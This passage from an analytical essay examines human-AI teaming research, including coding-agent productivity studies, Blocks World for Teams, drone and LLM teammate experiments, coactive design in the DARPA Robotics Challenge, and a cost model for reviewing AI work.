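*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains such queues with the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, under which speeding up one stage doesn't raise total output if a later stage is the bottleneck. The paper cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Teams that made heavy use of AI merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided its bottleneck by changing what counted as enough review. Whether that was wise depends on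 how good the automated reviews were, which the study did not measure directly.

Automating code review created new work for developers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. Some have also begun directing several reviewing agents at once.

The critics would expect this, but each new layer of work may be smaller than the last. If a machine takes over a ten-hour task and leaves two hours of checking, and a second machine takes over the checking and leaves a fifth as much work, a person has 24 minutes of work left. The substitution myth is still false here because the work has changed twice, but very little of it is left for the person. Researchers would have to measure the hours at each layer to know whether real work follows this pattern, but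 the studies here mostly count pull requests and reviews.

### How much of the gain survives

If AI simply multiplied human ability, a developer who wrote code three times as fast would also release three times as much software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested something close to this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared users of AI tools with similar developers and counted commits, the small batches of changes that developers save as they work.

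Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The gap is even larger for the newest agents when measured separately. According to LeadDev, they raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

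Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by a "weak link": AI speeds up some stages of the work, and the human stages hold back the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and anything well below 1 means that each needs the other. In a standard economic formula, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

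output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI's contribution and H is the human's. Both start at 1, and the weights of one-half assume that the two matter equally. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and no increase in A can raise it by more than 26%. If the human contribution had a weight of only one-fifth, that limit would be 71%. AI can raise the limit further by taking over some of the human stages, which changes the weights.

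The law of stretched systems fits this evidence fairly well. The software company raised its target when its tools got faster, and its developers didn't get shorter hours. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. But an executive chose that target, and a different executive might have used some of the gain to give people time off.

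Automation can still be worthwhile when it changes the work. A task that used to take ten hours and now takes two hours of supervision has changed, but it is also much cheaper. A 30% rise in releases is a large gain by the standards of most new tools. The company's spending on its main AI coding tool reached $856 per developer a month, which is small compared with a developer's salary. A better reason to doubt the benefit is that Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app stores but no rise in total app use, so some of the extra software may have had little value.

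Employers can plan badly if they assume that automating one task leaves the amount of other work unchanged. An employer that expects 180% more coding to produce 180% more software will hire too few reviewers, just as the Pentagon underestimated how many people its drones would need.

### Where substitution comes close to working

Bradshaw and colleagues write that more autonomy requires different expertise and "not always fewer humans", which allows that it sometimes requires fewer. The pocket calculator is a good example. In *Getting the right human-machine mix*, Collins quotes the designer Don Norman calling a person with a calculator "a perfect collaboration". The person decides what to work out and the machine does the arithmetic. The work still changes slightly, because someone who never does sums by hand may be slower to notice that a mistyped digit has made the answer ten times too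 large.

A thermostat replaces someone who would keep adjusting the heating, and an automatic lift replaces an attendant, leaving the passenger to press a button. A person can set either machine in a moment, and both are so reliable that hardly anyone checks the result. When one fails, people usually notice before it does much harm.

The Patriot lacked these advantages. It had to classify objects from uncertain signs, and the crew had little time to notice a mistake and either stop the launch or abort the missile in flight. AI coding tools fall in between. A developer can often describe a small change in one sentence and see immediately whether it works, so for that task the tool nearly replaces the person who would have written the code. For a change to a payment system that thousands of customers use, someone still has to check whether the code is right, which can take longer than the AI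 took to write it.

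## Does more autonomy make a team worse when coordination is neglected?

The critics expect problems when a person has to work with a capable machine but cannot see what it is doing. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested this with a computer game.

They were responding to the common expectation that more autonomy makes a system perform better, and quoted a Pentagon roadmap as an example. They predicted that more autonomy would reduce the burden on a human partner, who would spend less effort directing the machine. But it would also increase what they called opacity, the difficulty of seeing or anticipating what the machine is doing. If designers did nothing about opacity, its harm would eventually outweigh the benefit of the lower burden, and the team would perform best at some middle degree of autonomy.

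### Collecting blocks with a silent partner

In the game, called Blocks World for Teams, a person and a software agent each move a figure around a map with nine rooms. They must deliver coloured blocks from the rooms to a drop zone in a set order of colours. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room.

The agent came in four versions:

| Version | What the person tells the agent to do | What the agent decides |
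|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Each action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| Combined steps | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| Find or deliver | Find a block of a given colour, or deliver it | Which room to search next |
| Whole job | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, which block to fetch, and when to deliver it |

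Johnson and colleagues wanted to rule out over-trust and under-reliance so that only burden and opacity would vary. They built an agent that never made mistakes and remembered everything it had seen. They also limited people to the commands for each version of the agent, so nobody could give step-by-step commands to the version that did the whole job.

The agent reported only that it had finished an assigned task. It didn't tell the person which blocks it had seen or which one it was going to fetch.

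Johnson and colleagues ranked the four versions using Sheridan and Verplank's levels and a measure of how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive.

Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology practised the game and then played one round with each version.

### What happened

The results supported the predictions about burden and opacity. As autonomy increased, people found the agent less demanding and gave it fewer commands, but felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Chi-square tests on these rankings gave values of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, both well above the 7.8 needed for significance.

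The evidence on performance is much weaker. Teams finished fastest on average at an intermediate degree of autonomy, but the differences in time were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). If autonomy had no effect, differences at least this large would still appear in about one experiment in five.

Johnson and colleagues think mistakes wasted too little time to show up in the completion times. Duplicated work might add 30 seconds, but completion times varied by about 160 seconds between rounds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation, an experiment like this would need roughly 450 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference.

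They also point out that 20 of the 24 participants (83%) did not have their fastest round with the whole-job agent. This is weak support because there were four versions of the agent. If all four were equally good, the whole-job version would still fail to be fastest for an average of 18 participants (75%), and chance alone would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

The records of coordination problems are better evidence. With the whole-job agent, both players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, although the team needed only one of each. This hardly ever happened with the other versions, which let the person choose the colours. The whole-job agent also far more often blocked the person from entering rooms.

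Players lost ten blocks in 96 rounds, by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five losses came in rounds with the whole-job agent and three with the single-step agent. Johnson and colleagues attribute the five to opacity and the three to workload. Both explanations are plausible, but ten losses are too few to establish either.

When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose the find-or-deliver version and 17% chose the whole-job version. They also significantly preferred to play with the find-or-deliver agent again. Their reasons included that it was "automatic, but still have control" and that it was the cleverest, although the whole-job agent could do more.

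The experiment also shows that a busy agent does not necessarily mean a productive team. The agent spent much less time waiting for commands as its autonomy increased, but the teams did not finish significantly sooner. Some of the whole-job agent's extra activity was fetching blocks that its partner was already carrying.

### The missing conditions

The critics claim that more autonomy makes a team worse *when coordination is neglected*. Testing that condition requires running the most autonomous agent both with and without good communication, but Johnson and colleagues ran only the version without it. They left out communication on purpose and defend the choice as realistic because many existing systems are just as opaque.

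If the whole-job agent had displayed the colour it was going to fetch and the duplicated trips had stopped, this would have supported the critics' view that the trouble comes from missing information. Coactive design, their alternative to levels of automation, is meant to identify such information needs. But the problem would also have been easy to fix without reducing the agent's autonomy.

In the experiment, communication probably also fell as autonomy rose, so the results can't separate their effects. An agent given a series of small tasks can report each time it finishes one, while an agent whose only task is to achieve the whole goal has nothing to report until the end. Participants gave "shared information" as a reason for preferring the find-or-deliver agent.

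The agent also never worked alone in any round. The whole-job agent could finish without help, so timing it working alone would have shown whether the person sped it up or slowed it down.

These conditions would be fairly easy to add, since *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that the game is open source.

Schuster and Jentsch (2013), in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, suggest changing the task instead. If a person and a robot watch different rooms in one building, someone who leaves the robot's room may enter the person's, so the two have a reason to keep sharing information. They have much less reason to if they watch separate buildings. Schuster and Jentsch propose that high autonomy harms people's awareness of the situation only when the task gives them little need to share information, but they say this still has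 to be tested. The blocks game suggests that a need to share information isn't enough, because both players needed to know which block the other was fetching, but the agent had no way to tell its partner.

### What people tell each other in the same game

People who can talk freely do share this information. *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues on the game and its successor, describes a second experiment in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight. About 60% of their communication was either progress updates, such as saying they had picked up a block, or reports of which blocks were in which rooms.

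When the required order of colours was simple, players mostly discussed where blocks were and who should do what. As the order became more complex, they communicated more, and progress updates became the most common kind of message.

The teams could have finished without any of these messages, so this is soft interdependence. The experiment gives a designer a good idea of what the silent agent should have been telling its partner. Johnson and colleagues call soft interdependence "a performance factor" in their heading, but they report no result on how well the teams performed, and they had no silent teams for comparison. People thought these messages were worth sending, but that doesn't prove the messages helped.

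### Later tests of the middle peak

Later experiments don't reliably find a peak at middling autonomy. The ones described here also differ from the blocks game in important ways. In several, the agent communicates fairly well, so the lack of a peak there doesn't refute a prediction about what happens when coordination is neglected.

The result closest to a peak comes from Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*. They analysed results from 41 people who each supervised four simulated drones looking for soldiers. The team had to label each target as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the person then chose a safe route for a convoy. Everyone tried four arrangements:

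| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone does after finding a target | Leaves the labelling to the person | Suggests a label | Selects a label and waits for confirmation | Labels the target, and the person can change it |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose an unsafe route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

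Teams identified significantly more targets under consent and veto than under the other two arrangements. Consent and veto did not differ significantly, so performance rose and then levelled off. However, people corrected fewer of the drones' mistakes under veto, which is a reason to prefer consent. Rebensky and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Ruff and others in which teams did best under consent.

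The problem under veto was different from the one in the blocks game. People could look up every label the drones had chosen, but many apparently stopped checking. Johnson and colleagues had excluded this kind of complacency about a machine that sometimes errs by making their agent perfect. Rebensky and colleagues left out drones that act without keeping a person informed, because they expected people to go on supervising the drones. Their experiment therefore couldn't show whether performance drops at that level of autonomy.

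They didn't report a score for the drones alone, but we can estimate one from their design. The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the remaining 24, so they would have identified 22 of 26 correctly, or about 85%. If the scores in the table count all 26 targets, teams did no better under the manual arrangement than the drones would have done alone, and under consent the person added about one correctly identified target per mission.

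*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) comes closer to testing high autonomy with good communication. Fifty people worked with an agent in a simulated office, sorting books and filing documents. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up their labels, so neither could do the whole job. Each person worked with one of five agents:

| Agent | What it did when it saw a reason to change task | Average score |
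|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Waited for a command | 206 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203 |
| High | Changed task and told the person | 211 |
| Adaptive | Chose among these responses to suit the situation | 220 |

The adaptive agent might, for example, bring a label if it was confident which colour the person needed, and ask if it wasn't. The paper concludes that team performance was best with this agent, but none of the differences in score was significant. With ten people per agent, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The average scores for the four fixed agents show no sign of a peak in the middle, since the low and moderate agents had the lowest averages.

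The office experiment also shows that making the agent communicate isn't enough to solve the problem. People answered only 27% of the low-autonomy agent's questions, and said they often missed its messages because they were concentrating on their own work. They also disliked suggestions that they change what they were doing. One was annoyed that the agent asked them to answer the door when they were already about to.

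People may not prefer the system that performs best. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a study of robots that combine a user's control signals with automatic ones, more autonomy improved performance but made users feel less in control. The students who preferred the find-or-deliver agent may have done so partly because they also wanted to feel in control. Their preference matters to a designer, but it is weak evidence that the team worked better.

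### Language-model teammates

Experiments with language models have produced yet another pattern. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, compared agents working alone with agents working alongside a simulated person. The share of tasks that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, completed rose with the person's involvement:

| | Agent alone | Equal partners | Person takes the initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
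| Coding | 39% | 52% | 64% |
| Research | 13% | 67% | 70% |

Here the least autonomous of the three arrangements did best. But Wu and colleagues adapted the tasks so that human participation would matter, often by giving the simulated person information the agent lacked. When the person took the initiative, they supplied relevant information at a fixed point. The scores therefore reflect the value of that information more than the effect of autonomy. A newer model might also need less help.

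In the equal partnership, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a research proposal in 87% of cases, but none was good enough to pass. Wu and colleagues found that it tended to finish without engaging its partner. This resembles the failure the critics had in mind, although the model also passed none of these tasks when it worked alone.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included solo runs, which the blocks game lacked. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model decided which. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

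Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. When their own route was shorter or the routes were equal, they almost always moved first. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they gave the person the first move in 78% to 83% of games. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and didn't adjust its choices sensibly to whose route was shorter.

These results suggest that a capable agent can work out when to involve a partner, without a designer fixing its level of autonomy in advance. They also show why it is a mistake to judge teamwork by how often a machine consults people, because a machine that never does so may be neglecting its partner or may have the better route. But the human players were four of the paper's authors, and the maze removed most of the difficulty of coordination. The model could see both figures at all times, which neither player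 in the blocks game could do.

More communication can also make a team worse. Ju (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied people who made advertisements with either an AI agent or another person. Teams with an AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker and better text than the human teams, but worse images. In the teams with an AI agent, messages about the task were associated with higher productivity and quality, while personal conversation was associated with lower productivity and quality. Personal conversation improved productivity in the human teams. Ju didn't vary the agent's autonomy, but the contrast suggests that some habits of good human teams shouldn't be copied in teams with an AI agent.

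Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the support for coordination. In 1,482 sessions with simulated people, adding collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three, when they added a shared memory and required a designated participant to approve certain actions. This supports the critics' emphasis on coordination, but the experiment changed the team's size and make-up rather than the agent's autonomy. Simulated people may also read every message, unlike the office workers who were too busy to notice what their agent was asking.

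## Does designing for interdependence work better than designing by level?

The silent agent in the blocks game needed a way to show its partner which block it would fetch. Coactive design is meant to reveal such needs before anyone builds the machine. Johnson and colleagues described the method in their 2014 paper. Most of the evidence for it comes from three contests in which their institute's team operated a humanoid robot.

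### Three requirements

The method looks for three things that people and machines need from each other. All of them apply in both directions:

- **Observability.** Each party can see what matters about the other's status and about what the other knows of the team, the task and the surroundings. It must also be able to interpret what it sees.
- **Predictability.** Each party acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it, and takes the other's likely actions into account.
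- **Directability.** Each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Most of the ten challenges for team players fit under these headings. The tenth, limiting the effort that coordination takes, does not, and Johnson and colleagues don't address it directly. But they warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, so a designer should provide only as much of each quality as is needed.

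### The interdependence analysis table

Coactive design has three steps, which designers usually repeat several times. They identify the possible relationships between the parties, choose which ones to support and build the means to do so, and then evaluate how each change affected the rest of the system.

The first step uses an interdependence analysis table. On the left, the designer breaks the task into subtasks, as in an ordinary task analysis, and lists the capacities each one requires, such as knowledge, sensing or strength. The remaining columns cover the alternative ways of sharing the work. Each alternative has one column for the party who performs the subtask and one for each party who might support it. The designer then colours the cells, and the colours mean different things in the two kinds of column:

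| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the work is to get done |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

An orange performer paired with an orange supporter indicates hard interdependence. For example, a robot that can lift up to 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A yellow or green supporter indicates soft interdependence, which the designer can use or ignore. If the supporter is red, the performer must do the task alone.

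In the second step, the designer chooses which of these relationships to support, works out what each requires, and devises a display, control or behaviour to provide it. Johnson and colleagues expect this to remain more of an art than a science. The third step is needed because a new mechanism can, elsewhere in the system, create a dependency or remove a useful one.

### Planning a robot's footsteps

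The team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The operator worked remotely and saw only what the robot's sensors sent back. In the first contest, held in simulation, every signal was delayed by at least half a second.

Here is a simplified table for walking across rough ground. The colours are illustrative, but they follow the team's descriptions of what the robot and operator could do:

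| Subtask | Capacity required | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a route | Recognise ground that is too rough | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Place the steps | Judge slope and distance | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Keep balance | React within a fraction of a second | Yellow | Red | Red | Not applicable |

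The software could lay out footsteps only along a straight line, so the operator had to find a way around bad ground. The operator could misjudge the ground, and the software could help by marking risky steps. The software saved time by laying out a whole row of steps at once, and the operator could correct any that were badly placed.

The operator could do almost nothing to help the robot balance, because it might be falling before the operator saw it tip. No display or control would fix that, so the team put a lot of effort into making the walking software reliable.

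If the designer lets the operator correct the software's footsteps, the operator has to see the ground and the planned steps (observability), see the steps before the robot takes them (predictability), and be able to move them (directability). The IHMC team's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), describes an interface that meets all three requirements. The operator drags a ring across a map to set where the robot will go and which way it will face. The planned footsteps appear on the scanned ground, coloured by estimated danger based on their tilt and distance from the previous step. The operator can move a single step, shift the destination slightly or choose another route.

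On the ten-level scale, this arrangement is close to level 5, where the computer acts once the person agrees. A designer asked to build a level 5 walking system would know that the robot had to wait for approval, but not that the operator needs a map of the ground and a way to fix one bad step without rejecting the whole path. A more careful designer could give planning and balance separate levels, and those levels would describe the finished arrangement fairly well, but the designer would have to work out the arrangement first.

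Unlike a level, the table doesn't record who has the final say if the operator and the software disagree about a step. Its colours also don't show whether help is worth the time it takes. If checking a step takes six seconds and a fall wastes five minutes, checking every step saves time only if more than one step in fifty would otherwise cause a fall. A robot that falls on one step in ten and a robot that falls on one step in five hundred would both be yellow, although checking every step would save time only for the first.

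### The robotics contests of 2013 to 2015

DARPA held the contests to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters. It restricted communication between robots and operators, partly to push teams towards autonomous solutions.

| | Virtual contest, 2013 | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Simulated Atlas | Real robots | Real robots |
| Work | Three tasks, five versions of each, 30 minutes per attempt | Eight tasks, 30 minutes each | Eight tasks within an hour |
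| Communication | Delay of at least half a second, limited data | Switched between a fast link and one with a tenth of the capacity and a one-second delay | Tighter limits than in the Trials |
| Competition | 26 teams | 16 opponents | 23 teams |
| IHMC's result | First, with 52 of 60 points | Second | Second, with all eight tasks done in 50 minutes 26 seconds |

In the virtual contest, the robot had to walk through mud, hills and debris, connect a hose and turn on a valve, and get into a car, drive it and get out. IHMC scored 52 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. The team had chosen to use more of its data allowance to keep the operator involved. Its robot fell twelve times, as often as Worcester's, and two lower-placed teams did better on speed. IHMC's advantage came from completing tasks, often after something had gone wrong.

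IHMC scored all 20 points for walking and 19 of 20 for the hose, but only 13 of 20 for driving. The operator drove with the arrow keys because lack of time and problems with the simulation's physics prevented the team from using the autonomous driving software it had developed. Manual driving was therefore a fallback, not a choice based on an analysis of interdependence.

The hose task provides the best evidence for the method. The team first recorded a successful attempt to grasp and lift the hose, then had the robot replay it. This often failed because the robot couldn't detect whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during playback. The team then made the script pause before each action, but the operator still had to abandon the script if something went wrong. In the final version, the operator could see the next action and change, repeat or skip it.

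The team used 50 of these scripts over five attempts at the hose task. Half ran without any intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight failures. At that rate, about five out of six attempts using ten scripts would include at least one failure, so the operator had to be able to recover. The team had also kept a slow way of moving the robot's arm one joint at a time. The operator used it for only 1% of arm commands, but Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five attempts would have failed without it.

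They also point out that the interdependence table indicated what could go wrong with simple playback. But the team changed its approach only after "many frustrating failures", so the table may have been more useful for explaining the problem than for preventing it.

The hose is also relevant to a disagreement about observability. In the National Academies' *Common Challenges and Breakthroughs*, the roboticist Manuela Veloso suggests that people may not need to monitor or understand a robot if they trust it to ask for help when necessary. Many robots could work this way. For example, a robot that Terry Fong described in 2001 sent its operator a picture when it was unsure whether it could drive past an obstacle, and decided for itself if no answer came. But a robot can ask for help only if it recognises that something may be wrong, and Atlas could not recognise a bad grasp.

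### From the Trials to the Finals

The Trials required real robots to cross rough ground, climb a ladder, clear debris, open doors, cut through a wall, close valves, connect a hose and drive. Johnson reports that the team came second. It had decided early on to skip driving, and it scored nothing on the ladder, which it had never practised. Its robot fell during the valve task because the team forgot to make the robot stand up before walking.

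On the first day of the Finals, the robot fell twice and scored seven points out of eight. The first fall came when the operator ordered a long step down without first changing the robot's posture. A software bug, rushing, and oscillations possibly caused by the first fall contributed to the second fall, on the stairs. The next day the team worked more slowly and completed every task. According to The Robot Report, only three teams finished all eight tasks. KAIST, from South Korea, won the competition.

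Worcester had by then partnered with Carnegie Mellon University. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that their robot scored 14 of 16 points over the two days, without falling or needing anyone to reset it. IHMC's robot scored 15 but fell twice. In a real disaster, where nobody could reach the robot, Worcester's record might have been better.

IHMC needed more autonomy in the Finals than before because it had less time and communication was more restricted. It added computer vision, for example, to help the operator locate objects. Afterwards the team built longer behaviours that the robot could carry out alone, such as finding and picking up balls. The operator could still pause the robot, correct a misplaced footstep and let it continue.

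Coactive design is therefore compatible with a lot of autonomy. IHMC says its ultimate goal is "completing the DRC tasks completely autonomously" with fairly high reliability, and it describes its progress since the contest as adding "new levels of autonomy".

### How much credit the method deserves

Johnson and colleagues credit coactive design with making the system flexible and resilient. They also think it saved work during the nine months they had to prepare for the virtual contest. For instance, they decided not to try to make the robot recognise the hose, because a person could do it more reliably.

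IHMC's final report gives several other reasons for the team's success. The team already had substantial walking software. Operators practised on courses harder than the ones they expected, and had to requalify whenever the software changed. One part of the software could fail and restart without bringing down the robot, which IHMC calls a major reason for its results. In the Finals, a co-pilot read from a checklist of past mistakes while two other people planned the run. All the teams in the virtual contest used the same simulated robot, so hardware can't explain IHMC's lead, but any of these other advantages might.

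The contests also didn't compare designing for interdependence with designing by level, since the results don't show how the other teams designed their systems. Carnegie Mellon's own team, which finished third in the Finals, used an approach similar to IHMC's, according to The Robot Report. Its leader, Tony Stentz, said that "the robot does what the robot's good at" and the human does likewise, a principle that could have come from the Fitts list. This suggests that close cooperation between person and robot worked well, and that a team could achieve it without the critics' theory. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with their interface without coactive design. They claim that the method makes such results repeatable, which one team's success can't show.

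The people who assessed the method also invented it. All four people who wrote the seven myths article helped write a 2014 sequel, "Seven Cardinal Virtues for Human-Machine Teamwork", which took its examples from the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) looked back on all three contests in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* and acknowledged that the schedule had limited how much they could experiment.

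A better test would give several teams the same simulated robot and the same preparation time, and randomly assign each team a design method. Some would use interdependence tables, and others would assign a level to each function. A third group would do only an ordinary task analysis, because any careful study of the work might help. Student teams could do this fairly cheaply. Until someone runs such a test, the contests are good evidence that coactive design can produce an excellent system, but hardly any evidence that it does so more often than designing by level. Kaber's suggestion of starting with levels and moving to coactive design for the details remains reasonable.

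### Joint activity graphs

An interdependence table helps a designer before the work begins, but a robot can't consult it during a mission. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the same institute, introduces joint activity graphs, which describe joint work in a form that software can run. Each activity has five parts:

activity = (J, s, I, O, B)

J is the set of smaller activities that make up an activity, and s is the rule for combining their results. I and O are the activity's inputs and outputs, and B is the set of links that carry information between activities. Going to lunch, for example, consists of eating and paying, and s is "and" because both must succeed. If s were "or", eating without paying would also count as success.

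The links help the software work out who needs which information. For example, a drone may be following a route that was planned in another activity from a list of obstacles. Any news about an obstacle matters to that drone, so its teammates should pass the news on. The designer doesn't need to write a separate rule for each piece of news.

The graph doesn't specify who does each activity. A separate program, the engine, tracks who is taking part and applies the team's strategy as the situation changes.

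The researchers tested this with a version of capture-the-flag. Flying drones tried to carry off the enemy's flag, and could also move "smart mines" that disabled enemy drones. In simulation, the same graph worked for teams with three mines and anywhere from two to twenty drones. Drones planned routes around enemies that only a teammate could see, and if the drone going after the flag was disabled, another could take over. The researchers conclude that these teams did at least as well as centrally controlled ones and coped better with lost communication. They support this with examples from the games instead of scores. All the players were machines, so the games don't show whether people would find the graphs helpful.

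In one of these games, a drone was carrying a mine when the teammate going after the flag was disabled. The drone switched to fetching the flag, as it should have, but it couldn't pick up the flag while holding the mine, and kept trying. The designers had described both activities but had not planned for one interrupting the other. They concluded that designers have to provide for interruptions from the start, including any cleanup a machine must do before it changes task.

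### Machines whose behaviour nobody can list in advance

Both the table and the graph require someone to describe the work beforehand, and the table grows quickly as the team gets larger. If every party might perform each subtask with support from all the others, the table needs *n*² columns for a team of *n* parties. With ten required capacities, it has 40 cells for a person and a robot and 360 for a team of six. A designer can leave out combinations that make no sense, but only after considering them.

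The table also doesn't show how coordination changes over time. It can record that an operator is able to correct footsteps, but not that the operator is busy with another robot when a correction is needed. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) raises this objection to design methods such as coactive design, which it describes as qualitative or static. It proposes a computational toolkit for studying how coordination changes.

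AI agents built on language models are harder still, because people can ask them to do almost anything they can put into words. A designer can't list all those tasks, and a rating for one may not carry over to another of similar length, as GPT-5's uneven results on software tasks showed. A new model version can also make every rating out of date.

A designer could instead rate more general capacities, such as noticing a mistake or staying within a budget, and test each new version many times. The ratings would be less precise than those for Atlas's footsteps, but the designer wouldn't need to foresee every task.

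The three requirements are easier to apply to such agents than the table is. The designer of a coding agent can check whether developers can see which files it has changed, whether it warns them before departing from an agreed plan, and whether they can correct the plan without starting again. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) similarly argues that AI researchers in general should consider teamwork when they decide which abilities to build and how. AI agents would need their own tests to show whether following this recommendation improves results.

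Limits on authority may be even easier to apply, because they don't require an employer to predict everything an agent might do. The employer can require the agent to get approval before it spends money or deletes data. A scale of levels can express such a rule, as it can express the Pentagon's limits on weapons.

Observability may be the hardest of the three requirements to meet. Atlas's operator could usually tell whether the robot had grasped the hose by looking from another angle, but a developer can see every line of code an agent has written and still not know whether the program is safe to release. For work like that, the designer also has to give people a way to check the result in the time they have.

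## What becomes of interdependence when AI does the whole job

People will go on helping and checking machines only while they have a reason to. Bradshaw and colleagues gave one in their 2013 discussion of the sixth myth, writing that people and machines would remain fundamentally different "for the foreseeable future". Even the smartest machines would lack generality, if not depth, in how they reasoned, adapted, dealt with people and sensed the world. People, though fallible, would supply the observation, learning and sensitivity to context that help a group cope with surprises.

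Thirteen years later, the forecast looks wrong about reasoning. General-purpose models now write software, complete freelance projects in several fields and find new mathematics. Language models could attempt almost any task people can put into words well before they did many of them to a professional standard, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues expected machines to achieve depth more easily than breadth. The forecast has held up better on adapting to unfamiliar work, which models still do unevenly. It gave no date and no measure, so a defender could always say it covered only the next few years.

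Much of the critique doesn't depend on the forecast that AI will do the whole job. The ten-level scale mixes taskwork with teamwork however capable the computer is, and a machine's abilities still don't determine how much freedom people give it. The forecast does matter for the critics' claims about what people contribute to the work. Bradshaw and colleagues thought it obvious that machines could not take over tasks requiring sophisticated judgment, and they credited people with making work adaptable and resilient. If machines come to judge and adapt as well as people do, the critics will need another reason to expect interdependence to last.

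### What ability removes and what it leaves

As machines become more capable, hard interdependence disappears first, and soft interdependence may follow. But people also supply goals, acceptance and responsibility, which depend less on the machine's capability.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI agent for a new website, and the agent can do every part of the work. It still has to find out whether the owner wants more bookings or fewer no-shows. Someone has to decide whether the finished site is good enough to publish. If the site lists the wrong allergens, customers will blame the owner.

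A more capable agent could work out much of the goal from the restaurant's accounts and reviews, and ask about the rest. The owner could let a second program decide whether to accept the site, or test it on a few customers. Responsibility is different because it depends on law and custom, not on how well the agent designs websites. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that only people can be "problem holders", and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. A legislature could change that, and Britain's law on self-driving cars already moves responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to a company, whose staff may be far from the car.

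The critics' 2014 definitions cover only part of this. An agent that doesn't know what the owner wants lacks knowledge it needs, so by their definitions it is dependent. But it can build the site without being answerable for the allergens. To count responsibility as a dependence, the critics would have to define the activity as running a restaurant rather than building the site.

### When a reviewer is worth paying: an illustration

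Acceptance costs time on every job, so an employer has a reason to look for jobs that can do without it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent fails at a job with probability *f*, and a failure that nobody catches costs *L*. A review costs *c* and catches a share *d* of failures. Review pays when

*d* × *f* × *L* > *c*

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of failures. The middle columns show the average loss that one review prevents:

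| Job | *L* | *c* | Agent fails 30% of the time | Agent fails 5% of the time | Agent fails 0.5% of the time | Review stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart for an internal meeting | $50 | $10 | $12 | $2 | $0.20 | 1 failure in 4 |
| Newsletter to customers | $2,000 | $40 | $480 | $80 | $8 | 1 failure in 40 |
| Change to a payment system | $500,000 | $400 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 1 failure in 1,000 |

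When the agent fails 30% of the time, all three jobs are worth reviewing. At a 5% failure rate, the chart is no longer worth reviewing, and at 0.5%, neither is the newsletter. The payment system is worth reviewing until the failure rate falls below 0.1%.

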